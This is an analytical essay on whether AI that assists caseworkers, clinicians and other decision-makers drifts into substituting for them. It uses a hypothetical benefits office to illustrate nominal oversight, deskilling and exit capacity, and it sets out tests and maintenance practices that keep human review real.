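# Does AI that assists people inevitably end up replacing them, and what would it take to prevent it?

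## What augmentation, substitution and drift mean

Hospitals, courts, banks and welfare agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise the people who diagnose patients, set bail, approve loans and decide benefit claims. The institutions that buy these systems often present them as augmentation, meaning that the machine adds to what a person can do and the person still does the work. In substitution, the machine takes over the work. Researchers disagree about whether augmentation lasts. Some regard it as a slow form of substitution, while others think an institution can keep it up for as long as it is willing to pay for it.

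Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the vocabulary of augmentation to two papers of the early 1960s. J.C.R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague, in a partnership he called "man-computer symbiosis", while Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated it as a tool for raising a person's capacity to handle complex problems. Tong complains that writers have used such terms inconsistently ever since. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an office and still disagree about whether it is a case of augmentation.

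### Three questions that hide in one word

Much of that disagreement comes from running together who produces the output, who could still produce it, and how many people have jobs.

Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes augmentation from automation by who produces the output. The March edition of its *Economic Index report* defines augmentation as collaborative interaction in which the AI complements the user's abilities. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth, and as augmentation if the user asks for explanations or works through several drafts. The January 2026 edition classified 52% of conversations on Claude.ai as augmentation and 45% as automation. The same task can fall into either category. In the June 2026 edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of exchange,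 while the median session that did so in Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, took a single human prompt.

The difference between augmentation and substitution also shows in how people work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the steps that workers took with and without AI. Unaided workers' workflows matched one another 84.0% of the time. Workers who used AI for parts of a task matched the unaided workers 76.8% of the time. The figure fell to 40.3% for those who gave whole tasks to AI, and their work shifted from building things to reviewing and debugging them.

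None of these numbers shows whether the people involved could still do the task alone. *The AI Substitution Trap*, an unsigned blog post about an unfinished working paper, focuses on this capability and argues that AI augments work when workers stay practised and able to act independently. Similarly, one of the six conditions for genuine augmentation in *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) is that people keep the competence to catch errors and to carry on when the system is unavailable.

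Employment is also a separate matter. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies tasks country by country, counts a technology as substituting or augmenting only if it reduces the human labour a task needs, so an assistant that made doctors more accurate but saved them no time would be neither. We also can't learn much about the work from a steady headcount. Wu and colleagues note that firms in Singapore more often reported redesigning roles (18.9%) than cutting headcount (6.2%), and a redesigned role may require more judgement than the old one or hardly any.

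### The definitions, and how to check them

Augmentation is a use of AI in which people still do the work or make the real decisions, and could still do so without the system. Substitution is a use of AI in which the system in effect does the work or makes the decisions, even if a person formally signs off. Neither definition depends on whether people keep their jobs.

It is hard to tell whether people "truly decide", and a signature doesn't settle it. Nominal oversight is human approval that exists on paper but rarely detects or changes a wrong output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists things an inspector could check: how often reviewers reject or correct the output, what reasons they give, how long they spend, and what training they have had. It adds that a high correction rate does not by itself prove good oversight. According to the review *Man and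 machine* (2026), judges in one study followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the departures were corrections and how many were mistakes.

Two tests measure this more directly. An inspector can slip deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and withdraw any they miss before anyone acts on them. The institution can also switch the AI off for a sample of cases and measure how well people do the task unaided.

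The grid below, adapted from *The AI Substitution Trap*, distinguishes four situations by who produces the output and who could still produce it.

| | Human capability kept | Human capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| **AI assists** | People weigh the AI's advice, decide for themselves, and could do the work without it. This is augmentation. | People keep their posts and sign the decisions, but can no longer judge a case without the AI's advice. |
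| **AI performs** | The system does the work, while a practised group of staff can check it and take the work back. | The system does the work, and nobody inside the institution can check it properly or take it back. |

In the top right cell, people keep their jobs but no longer exercise judgement. The blog post calls this "deskilled augmentation", but by the definition above it is no longer augmentation, since the people could not do the work alone. It is not necessarily full substitution yet, because a reviewer may still change some outcomes by noticing a wrong address or a missing form. The planted-error test would show how much else reviewers can still catch.

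The bottom left cell shows the reverse case, where the institution has automated the task but kept the skill, perhaps by rotating staff through manual cases or retaining experts to check the machine. This is openly chosen substitution with exit capacity intact. Exit capacity is an institution's ability to carry on the work after it withdraws the system. A termination clause does not provide it, because an office may have the legal right to leave its supplier but no staff who know how to decide a claim.

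### Task, job or institution

The answer also depends on how much of the workplace one examines. Suppose an AI system summarises medical evidence for a caseworker. Someone who looks only at the summarising will see substitution. Across the whole job it may be augmentation, because the caseworker uses the time saved to reach a better decision. After ten years, the institution may find that none of its recruits learned to read a medical file.

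In a thought experiment, Anthropic removes from each job the tasks that people already bring to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket purchases and payment collection, which would make their job less skilled. Property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations, making their job more skilled. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) also treats a job as a bundle of tasks: when AI performs most of them, people tend to be left with exceptions, validation and supervision.

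AI that assists one group of workers can also reduce what another group needs to know. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm whose frontline workers refer hard problems to experts. If an AI tool helps the experts answer faster, referrals take less time, and the firm does best by requiring less knowledge of its frontline workers. This result comes from a model rather than data on real firms, but it shows why a survey of the experts alone would miss the change. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) recounts that automation researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the broader mistake of believing that a machine can take over one human task without changing anything around it.

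Measurement has to start with tasks, but for the work discussed here the institution is ultimately the unit that matters, because exit capacity belongs to the institution rather than to any single employee.

### Which deployments are consequential

A consequential deployment is a use of AI that materially affects someone's health, liberty, income, rights or safety. The test is what happens to that person if the output is wrong. For example, a wrongly refused disability claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent, which is more serious than an evening wasted on a bad film recommendation.

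The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the European Union's AI Act are likely cases. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) picks out employment decisions, creditworthiness, the administration of justice and education. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper about allocating humanitarian aid, quotes another entry, on systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance. The legal list is narrower than the definition. A family that wrongly goes without aid suffers the same harm whether or not a public authority is involved, but *AllotNet* points out that a charity running such a tool on its own caseload falls squarely under that entry only when it acts on behalf of a public authority.

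### Drift

Drift is movement from augmentation to substitution without an explicit decision to make the change. Political scientists use the word in a similar sense. In Galvin and Hacker's *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, it means that a policy's outcomes change because nobody updates its rules to fit new social and economic circumstances. An AI deployment can drift even when outside circumstances change little, because changes in workloads, habits and staff inside the office are enough to cause it.

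*The Architecture of AI Transformation*, a theoretical paper by Wolfe, Choe and Kidd (2025), gives the example of a customer service chatbot that begins by drafting replies for human agents. Later it handles whole categories of enquiry on its own, and eventually the company may eliminate a tier of its service staff. Gains in efficiency justify each step. Managers make many decisions along the way, but the process is still drift if they never decide to replace human judgement. If a ministry announces that software will determine claims from January, that is substitution by decision, however quickly it happens.

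An observer therefore has to apply the tests described above to the same deployment at two dates, and check the records for any authorisation of the change. One reading is not enough, partly because people can also move the other way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their earlier practice. On Claude.ai, the augmented share of conversations was 56% in January 2025, fell behind the automated share by August, and led again in November. But the users and their tasks changed over that period, so these figures cannot show what happened inside any single workplace.

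### A benefits office in its first month and five years later

A hypothetical benefits office, with made-up figures, illustrates the definitions. The office decides 100,000 claims a year. An AI system reads each application and recommends an award or refusal, but a written rule requires a caseworker to decide every claim.

In the first month, 60 caseworkers share the claims. Over 220 working days a year, each handles seven or eight claims a day, which leaves about an hour per claim. They read the file and form a view before opening the system's recommendation. The system is wrong on five claims in every hundred, and the caseworkers catch four of those five errors.

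The office then changes in ordinary ways, though nobody changes the rule. A software update moves the recommendation to the top of the screen. A backlog builds up, and a manager sets a daily target. Caseworkers have to write a justification to overrule the system but can agree with it in one click. Experienced caseworkers retire, and their successors learn the job using the system from the first day. Approvals now go quickly, so the office moves most of its caseworkers to answering phones and chasing missing documents.

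| | First month | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A caseworker decides every claim | A caseworker decides every claim |
| Caseworkers on the payroll | 60 | 60 |
| Caseworkers who decide claims | 60 | 6 |
| Time per claim | About 1 hour | About 6 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations that caseworkers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions, at a yearly rate | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Correct decisions in a test with the system off | 92% | 70% |
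| Share of normal volume the office could handle without the system | 85% | 12% |

The table holds the system's own error rate at 5% and excludes cases where a caseworker overrules a correct recommendation. The last row assumes that all 60 caseworkers could at first decide a claim unaided in 70 minutes, and that five years later only 15 could decide one unaided, taking two hours per claim.

The office has drifted, although its rulebook and payroll have not changed. Its oversight is now nominal by the planted-error test, its unaided performance has fallen by 22 percentage points, and it has lost most of its exit capacity. Yet 95.5% of its decisions are still correct, compared with 92% for the original caseworkers working alone. Drift is therefore different from falling accuracy, and someone defending the drifted office could cite that comparison.

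*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) also used a fictional scenario, asking survey respondents to imagine a welfare system in which staff cuts had left too few officers for the volume of AI decisions, so most went through without meaningful review. The invented office reaches much the same result without cutting any jobs. Its written rule is at least as strict as the one *AllotNet* proposes for aid agencies, which lets the system queue cases for human review but never reject anyone on its own. The office's six people comply with both rules while each approving 76 claims a day.

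### Three strengths of the claim about drift

People who warn that augmentation turns into substitution may mean any of three things, and evidence can refute one of them without refuting the others.

*Drift always happens.* In this version of the claim, every consequential deployment that starts as augmentation ends as substitution, whatever the institution does. If the claim includes a deadline, a single deployment that is still augmentation when the deadline passes would refute it. Without a deadline, a defender can always say that the deployment hasn't become substitution yet.

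*Drift happens unless resisted.* On this view, drift is the default, but an institution can hold it off through maintenance work, which means the continuing practice, training, measurement, staffing and enforcement that keep the human role real. Wu and colleagues lean toward this view when they write that the competence to oversee AI "does not persist automatically". An office that did none of this work and still had skilled caseworkers ten years later would count against the claim. Its supporters have to say in advance what counts as resistance, because if they infer resistance whenever skill survives, no evidence could prove them wrong.

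*Drift happens only under certain conditions.* These might include heavy caseloads or work in which nobody learns afterwards which decisions were wrong. Where the conditions are absent, augmentation would be stable without special effort. This version is incomplete without a list of the conditions, and it is wrong if drift is just as common where none of them holds.

Published warnings are often more guarded than they first sound. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls human supervision of AI "dynamically unstable" but grants that the forces behind the instability "do not necessarily predict collapse". Wolfe and colleagues say organisations "often" drift. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), summarising a 2021 paper by Raisch and Krakowski, reports that successive delegation *can* erode the human capacity that augmentation needs.

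The director of the benefits office has a different decision to make before the system arrives, depending on which of the three versions is true. If drift always happens, she must choose between letting software decide claims and not installing it. If drift happens unless people resist it, she needs to budget every year for keeping caseworkers in practice. If drift depends on conditions, she should look first at the caseload.

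## The claim that augmentation is substitution with a delay

If drift always happens, the director of the benefits office only buys time by insisting that caseworkers decide every claim. Sooner or later the software will decide claims in practice, whatever the rulebook requires. The case for this view has six premises:

1. AI systems keep getting better and cheaper, and people do not improve at the same rate.
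2. As the system gets faster, human review becomes the slow and costly step.
3. Workers' corrections become data for automating the work they correct.
4. Workers' skills fade as they stop practising, so their review adds less.
5. Organisations that remove the human step gain on competitors that keep it.
6. Managers measure speed and cost. They do not measure human capability, so they don't notice its loss.

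If all six hold everywhere, only the date of substitution is uncertain.

### How the pressure builds

The gap between systems and people is easiest to see in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. They first wrote everything themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents write whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The volume of code is a poor measure of quality, but it shows how much more there is to check, and no one suggests that the engineers' ability to check it has grown as much.

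*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) states the first premise as a theorem about an organisation that divides work between people and AI agents at the lowest risk-adjusted cost. If the AI's cost keeps falling, the cheapest division of work either shifts towards AI or stays the same. But the theorem holds only if human costs, the organisation's constraints and the cost of switching stay fixed. A law requiring a human decision would change the constraints, and better training might change the human costs. In the same model, organisations change in jumps, so an office could look stable for years and then reorganise in a single budget round.

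Human review becomes a bottleneck when software speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose a caseworker spends 50 minutes preparing a claim and 10 minutes checking it. If software does the preparation in one minute, checking goes from 10 of 60 minutes to 10 of 11. Even faster software can't bring the total below 10 minutes while a person still checks the claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the same point about cleaning in *The future of AI is already written*. A worker with a robotic arm has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms at once.

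There is some evidence that checking AI's work takes a lot of time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports that workers who handed whole tasks to AI were 17.7% slower than people working without it, while those who used AI for parts of a task were 24.3% faster. Only a quarter of the AI users handed over whole tasks, so the slowdown comes from a small group. A manager could respond to these figures by dropping the checking or by no longer handing over whole tasks. On this evidence, the second option is faster unless the AI's output is good enough to go unchecked.

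Corrections add to the pressure because each one leaves a record. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim because the applicant earned too much last month, and a caseworker awards it because the money was a one-off payment. The office's software can store the application, the wrong recommendation, the correction and the caseworker's reason. The supplier can train the next version on thousands of such records, or test it against them. If the new version stops making that mistake, caseworkers have one less thing to contribute. Managers can also use the log to see which kinds of claim caseworkers hardly ever correct, and those are the obvious ones to automate next.

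Such records are most valuable where other data are scarce, as in work that depends on judgement and local knowledge. Even a supplier that wants only to assist caseworkers cannot easily build a model that is unable to replace them, because a model that can draft a good decision can usually make one too. The office could instead withhold its logs from the supplier or forbid the supplier to train on them.

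The quality of the data also depends on the caseworkers' corrections. When a caseworker approves a wrong refusal, the log records it as correct, and a model trained on the log may learn the mistake. This is in some tension with the premise about fading skills, because if caseworkers lose their skills early, the office may run out of useful corrections before the system has learned enough to replace the caseworkers.

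The usual explanation for why skills fade is that people stop using them. *Ontological deskilling* describes how clinicians who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it and be corrected, and *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns that early-career physicians who rely too heavily on AI may never acquire the skill. The job also changes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, often with limited insight into how the model reached its conclusion.

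Experiments are needed to measure how much skill people lose, but the benefits office shows why the loss would matter. At first its system is wrong on 5% of claims and caseworkers catch 80% of those errors, which raises accuracy by 4 percentage points. Suppose they also wrongly overturn 1% of the correct recommendations, which lowers accuracy by just under 1 point. Review then improves accuracy by about 3 points overall. Five years later, caseworkers catch only 10% of the errors but wrongly overturn as many correct recommendations as before. Review now adds half a point and takes away nearly 1, so the office would make fewer mistakes without it.

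Human review can start to lower accuracy even if reviewers lose no skill. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, caseworkers who still catch 80% of its errors add 0.8 points of accuracy but take away 0.99 by overturning correct decisions. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises this possibility for medicine, because clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends human review purely on accuracy. But the calculation treats all errors as equal, and reviewers who catch few errors might still be worth keeping if they catch the ones that would leave someone homeless.

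Competition can force a manager to replace reviewers she would rather keep. If one insurer drops its human reviewers and cuts its prices, rivals have to match it or lose customers. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that benchmarking and peer pressure make replacing people look like strategic competence, and that capital markets reward quick gains more reliably than investment in apprentices. Firms can feel these pressures before they lose any customers. The premise about competition is weaker for a public benefits office, whose claimants can't take their claims elsewhere. The nearest equivalent there is a finance ministry that compares the cost per claim across agencies.

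Such comparisons favour what managers can count. Rohde describes a chain of five steps:

1. The AI produces plausible work.
2. Managers infer that it has replaced the capability behind the work.
3. They freeze hiring, thin out the staff and depend more on outside platforms.
4. Checking costs build up, while practical knowledge drains away and fewer apprentices enter.
5. Across many firms, these losses leave industries and institutions more fragile.

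No one in this chain has to act in bad faith. Labour is one of an organisation's most visible costs, while judgement and informal review are hard to measure. Wolfe and colleagues likewise blame measures such as response time and cost per interaction.

Managers can misjudge even how fast people work with AI. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced developers working on their own large codebases took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Those tools are now old, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up, as well as by how much.

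An institution can make the premise about measurement false in its own case. If the benefits office regularly runs the planted-error and switch-off tests, its managers will see the loss of capability as it happens. They may still accept the loss, but it would no longer be accidental.

### How far its supporters go

The writers who come closest to this view each accept only part of it. Barnett and colleagues accept the most. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and they expect AI to augment workers in the short run only because its abilities are still limited. In the long run, they argue, systems that fully substitute for human labour will be so much more competitive that their creation is "inevitable". They give no date for this. They expect machines to take over virtually all jobs across the economy, but they do not argue separately that each hospital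 or court will hand over its decisions.

Most of Mechanize's evidence is about invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876, and the Aztecs and the Spanish separately developed irrigation, currency and standing armies. These cases support the idea that somebody will build a technology once it becomes possible, but they are much weaker evidence that a benefits agency must let the technology decide claims. Mechanize concedes that delaying or regulating a technology's use may be possible. It also has a commercial interest in the prediction, and its essay ends with a job advertisement. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the essay's determinism and argues that societies can still influence which technologies they develop first.

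Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a narrower claim about software. He says programming is in a "centaur phase", a term from chess, where a human paired with a computer could once beat any computer playing alone. According to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026), he thinks this phase may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. Infobae's *La "fase centauro"* (2026) describes AI first doing part of the work under human supervision, then doing all of it under supervision, and finally no longer needing supervision.

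This is the delayed-substitution view applied to one occupation. Amodei expects the disruption to spread to law, consulting, finance and medicine. But he says demand for software engineers may rise during the centaur phase, and Infobae reports that he does not entirely rule out lasting demand for a human touch. His prediction is mainly about what AI will be able to do without people. A court could still require a judge once AI could do the work alone, and the judge might or might not still have a real role.

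In medicine, Dean and Symons (2026) identified seven mechanisms of "augmentation drift" in *Can AI Augmentation Exist Without Eventual Replacement?*, a talk to the American Medical Informatics Association, and introduced a nine-domain grid for assessing how likely a clinical tool is to drift. In the published abstract, they do not list the mechanisms or domains, and they claim only that assistive AI "may become substitutive". A grid for assessing the risk would be of little use if every tool carried the same risk, so their position is closer to the view that drift depends on conditions.

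Wolfe and colleagues also do not claim that replacement is inevitable. Their framework places ordinary AI assistants for individual workers on the side that reduces the human role, because such tools gradually take over routine effort. In their view, the drift towards substitution therefore begins with the first deployment. But they want organisations to recognise this pattern and choose differently, and they describe a fourth approach, "collaborative intelligence", that would enlarge the human role.

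Several papers describe a sequence from augmentation to automation but do not claim that it is inevitable. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) sets out three stages in which organisations use AI to augment tasks, then automate them and finally redesign whole workflows, though one organisation can be in several stages at once. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* frames the medical debate as "augmentation now, automation later". Rohde criticises the language of inevitability and expects labour protections and regulation to slow or redirect the process in some countries.

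Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, dispute the inference that better AI systems will replace people. They divide knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI shrinks the work of execution, but that greater capability alone will not automate deciding and delivering. They point out that AI has not caused mass layoffs even in software engineering, where it is most capable and faces few regulatory barriers, and they expect most other professions to be better protected.

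This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in employment, but substitution can happen without job losses. The three layers also fit some work better than others. They suit programming, where an engineer decides what a program should do before an agent writes it. In the benefits office, however, the AI's recommendation is a proposed decision, so the software has already entered the layer that is supposed to resist substitution.

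### A date and a measure

Evidence can refute the claim only if its supporters fix a date and a measure of substitution. Amodei has given a date. *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he said AI models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months, though he admitted he was unsure of the pace. The early end of that range passed in July 2026, and the late end is January 2027.

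It is harder to measure how far substitution has gone. An observer could call programming fully substituted or mostly human, depending on which figure she chose. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code. Fortune (2026) reported that the share across Anthropic was 70% to 90%. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. A study in *Science* estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The figures come from different dates, which explains some of the gap.

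The four figures also don't measure whether people can still do the work. Platformer later reported that Cherny had not written any code for more than six months, but he may still be able to code as well as ever.

The claim could be made testable by predicting that every consequential deployment that passes both the planted-error test and the switch-off test in 2026 will have failed at least one of them by the end of 2036, whatever the institution spent on preventing it. The pass marks have to be fixed in advance. A more cautious supporter might predict that 90% will fail, which would be a useful forecast but would not show that failure is inevitable.

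### Whether institutions can repair a lapse

Even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose that every deployment has a 5% chance each year of shifting from augmentation to substitution, and that the shift is irreversible. The share that is still augmentation after *t* years is 0.95^*t*, which is 60% after 10 years, 36% after 20, and closer to zero every year after that. The 5% is an invented figure, but any constant rate above zero also takes the share towards zero. This makes the argument attractive, because its supporters don't have to show that the shift is fast or even likely in a given year.

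The reply is that institutions can repair lapses. Suppose that each year 20% of the lapsed deployments return to augmentation, perhaps because an audit exposes the problem and the office retrains its staff. If *p* is the share of deployments that are augmentation this year, next year's share is 0.95*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*). The share stops changing when yearly lapses equal yearly repairs, so 0.05*p* = 0.20(1 − *p*). The long-run share is therefore 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. A deployment stays augmentation for an average of 20 years, then stays lapsed for an average of 5, so it is augmentation 80% of the time.

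Under these assumptions, every deployment that runs for long enough still lapses. A supporter of the inevitability claim could fairly point this out, but the lapse would no longer be final.

A more realistic model might include both kinds of lapse. Suppose that each year 20% of lapsed deployments recover and another 5% become impossible to repair, for example because the last experienced staff have left. The table compares the three cases.

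| Years since deployment | Still augmentation: no lapse is repairable | Still augmentation: 20% of lapses repaired each year | Still augmentation: 20% repaired and 5% made permanent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 81% | 79% |
| 20 | 36% | 80% | 72% |
| 50 | 8% | 80% | 55% |
| 100 | Under 1% | 80% | 36% |

In the last column the share eventually falls to zero, so the inevitability claim is technically true. But it takes a century to reach the level that the first case reaches in 20 years. Few administrators would plan a benefits system around a change that slow, and the software would be unrecognisable long before then.

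Institutions also withdraw systems. If they retired 10% of their augmentative deployments each year while 5% lapsed into substitution, only a third would ever lapse, even with no repair. That figure may be too low, though, because an office that replaces one recommendation tool with another keeps the same staff and habits. It therefore makes more sense to track the office than the product.

The rates can also change. If better systems raised the yearly lapse rate from 5% to 20% while the repair rate stayed at 20%, the long-run share of deployments that have not lapsed would fall from 80% to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if the lapse rate stayed at 5% and the repair rate dropped to 5%. Even at 80%, a fifth of deployments are lapsed at any given time. In the benefits office, the drifted system made 3,500 more wrong decisions a year than the original arrangement, which would add up to 17,500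 over five years at that level.

The dispute therefore depends on whether institutions can repair a lapse, and in theory repair may get harder with time. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models "adaptive capacity", roughly the ability to solve the next problem when it differs from the last. People maintain this capacity by exploring problems for themselves. In the model, capacity recovers on its own to a high stable level after a small dip, but keeps declining once it falls below a threshold.

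AI that does the exploring in people's place brings the high level and the threshold closer together until they meet and both disappear. An institution in that position could not restore its old capacity with a single training course. It would have to cut back the AI's role enough for the high level to exist again, and then rebuild skill past the threshold. In the model, AI can also increase people's exploration by making unfamiliar possibilities easier to investigate. The model describes a mechanism and does not estimate how often real offices cross the threshold.

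In the benefits office, 15 of the 60 caseworkers could still decide a claim without the software after five years. While they remain, the office can take them off the phones and have them train the others. After they retire, it will have to recruit people who learned the work somewhere else. If other agencies have used similar software for as long, there may be hardly anyone to recruit.

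## The reply that augmentation lasts while institutions maintain it

On this view, augmentation is something an institution maintains, and a supplier cannot build it into a tool. If two benefits offices bought the same software at the same time, five years later caseworkers at one might still catch its mistakes and be able to decide claims without it, while staff at the other approved whatever it recommended. The difference would come from what each office did in those years. In the earlier calculation about lapses and repairs, maintenance would lower the yearly risk of a lapse and raise the chance of repairing one.

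Most arguments for keeping people skilled start from the mistakes AI makes, so they get weaker as AI improves. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, avoids this by imagining a system that carries out every task flawlessly once people have set its goals. Someone still has to decide what the benefits system is for, explain a refusal to the claimant and change a rule that turns out to be unjust. People learn to do this partly by working on claims, which is why Yao writes that "delegation requires maintenance". Most people stopped using logarithm tables without any harm, but in Yao's view maintenance becomes essential when the work is consequential, other people treat the output as evidence of human judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons or challenge the result. A benefit refusal meets all three conditions, though the argument doesn't show, and Yao doesn't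 claim, that every caseworker must be able to decide every claim alone.

### Six conditions

Wu and colleagues describe in more detail what an institution would have to maintain. Their white paper, from a 2026 workshop of academics, companies and regulators, gives six conditions for genuine augmentation. The last column of the table below applies them to the benefits office.

| Condition | What has to hold | How the benefits office could fail |
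|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | The gain survives a full count of review, exceptions, rework and strain on staff | Claims close faster, but appeals staff spend the saved hours undoing bad refusals |
| Meaningful human control | People have the competence, time, information and authority to catch errors, overrule the system and carry on without it | Each caseworker approves 76 claims a day |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Named people are responsible for decisions, escalation and fallback | The system goes down and nobody knows who may decide urgent claims |
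| Deepening learning | Staff keep building expertise and judgement | Recruits never learn to read a medical file |
| Career pathways | Entry-level jobs and routes upward survive | The office stops hiring trainees |
| Job purpose | The work still gives people motivation and agency | Software weighs the evidence while caseworkers chase missing documents |

An institution can check the first three conditions when it designs and launches a system, and again at periodic reviews. The other three need repeated observation over years. A deployment can therefore pass at launch and fail later, even if no procedure changes. Wu and colleagues explain that this happens because the tasks easiest to hand to AI, which are plentiful, rule-bound and easy to check, are also the ones on which junior staff learn judgment. If trainees stop doing them, the people who supervise the system in ten years will never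 have learned to recognize a bad decision.

The conditions are stricter than the definition of augmentation used here. Skilled caseworkers could make every real decision and still find the job dull, which would fail the sixth condition. Wu and colleagues leave each sector to set its own thresholds. They applied the conditions to Singapore's labour statistics, in which 70.7% of firms using AI reported higher productivity. They concluded that this didn't show that even the first condition was met, since the statistics omit much of the time people spend checking and repairing AI's work, as well as any AI that staff use unofficially.

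### Two kinds of record

Wu and colleagues propose collecting the missing evidence in a workflow record for each deployment. The record describes the process used before the AI, the tasks and authority given to the system, the points where people review or overrule it, and the fallback procedures. It also logs significant errors, the total effort including checking and repair, and the effects on workers' skills and progression. The organisation can use the record to decide whether to expand, revise or discontinue the deployment.

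In the benefits office, comparing the first month's entry with the fifth year's would reveal the drift, even though the written rule had not changed. But somebody has to make the comparison, and a record kept only by managers would miss whatever staff don't tell them. Wu and colleagues therefore want to check the record against employee surveys and other sources.

Yao proposes a document that an institution could write earlier, before it deploys anything. It starts from the question "what will people stop learning if this system works?" Sometimes the answer is harmless. Otherwise the institution writes a capacity impact statement containing five judgements, which the benefits office might fill in as follows:

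1. What changes, and who is responsible: the system now reads the file and proposes a decision, and the head of casework answers for the change.
2. What ability the old practice built: caseworkers learned to weigh conflicting evidence, for example to tell a one-off payment from regular income.
3. Who needs that ability: caseworkers need it to check the system, appeals staff need it to reopen cases, and claimants need someone who can explain a refusal.
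4. How the new workflow keeps the ability in use, and what evidence would show it: caseworkers decide one claim in five before seeing any recommendation, and the office tests their unaided accuracy every quarter.
5. What observable event triggers a review or repair: unaided accuracy falls below 88%.

The first four entries could easily turn into paperwork, and Yao acknowledges the danger of "empty compliance exercises". The fifth is harder to fake if it contains a number, because an outsider can check whether accuracy fell below that number and what the office did next. Yao suggests adding the statement to existing procurement or review procedures and keeping it brief for low-stakes tools.

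### How much depends on the tool

A tool's design still affects how much an institution has to do to maintain augmentation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, make the economic case for AI that complements workers. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Of the three tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one guides people with no specialised training through each step of a repair. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic and generates realistic practice cases, much as a flight simulator does for pilots. An airline that bought the second tool would have less to do itself to keep its mechanics skilled, because the tool would provide some of their practice.

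Acemoglu and colleagues give an example from the US patent office, where almost 80% of examiners had, by June 2024, used AI features that find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. The tool makes examiners' expertise more valuable if they spend the saved time on harder comparisons, but it may simply save labour if they only get through the same tasks faster. Acemoglu and colleagues lean towards the first reading but call their answer tentative.

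They argue that the market will supply too few tools that complement workers. Managers may prefer workers who are easy to replace, because such workers have less power to claim a share of the profits, and suppliers build what managers want to buy. Their nine policy directions include taxing spending on workers and on software more equally, giving workers a say in how firms deploy AI, and giving them more control over the expertise that firms record to train AI. The last would affect the benefits office's log of corrections. Public money also gives governments influence. In 2023, government insurance programmes accounted for 43% of US health spending, so they could favour tools that support clinicians.

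However, a tool can be pro-worker in this sense without counting as augmentation. Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen licensing rules so that, for example, nurse practitioners with better tools can take on some of the work of doctors. A nurse who can make a diagnosis only with the tool has gained a capability that she would lose if somebody switched it off. Their definition concerns how valuable people's skills are, but exit capacity depends on people still having those skills. The economist Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that their paper never makes clear what pro-worker AI is.

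### The maintenance work, item by item

The table shows how the benefits office might organise the main kinds of maintenance work. The frequencies are examples, since the right ones depend on how fast skills fade and how serious the errors are.

| Work | Who does it | How often | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice quota | Caseworkers, on claims drawn at random | Every week | Skills fade from disuse |
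| Tests of unaided performance | An examiner from outside the casework team | Every quarter | Skills fade and nobody notices |
| Seeded errors | Auditors who don't report to the casework manager | All year, at random | Reviewers approve without looking |
| Entry-level training posts | The head of staffing, with experienced caseworkers as teachers | A new intake each year | Experienced staff retire without successors |
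| Time allowed per review | The director, through a daily cap on claims | Reassessed every six months | Backlogs turn review into a formality |
| Authority to overrule | Senior managers, who also review how staff use it | Every month | Caseworkers see an error and let it through |
| Outage drills | The whole office | Twice a year | The fallback plan fails when the office first needs it |
| Protected funding | The ministry or board that sets the budget | Fixed for several years | Cuts to the other seven |

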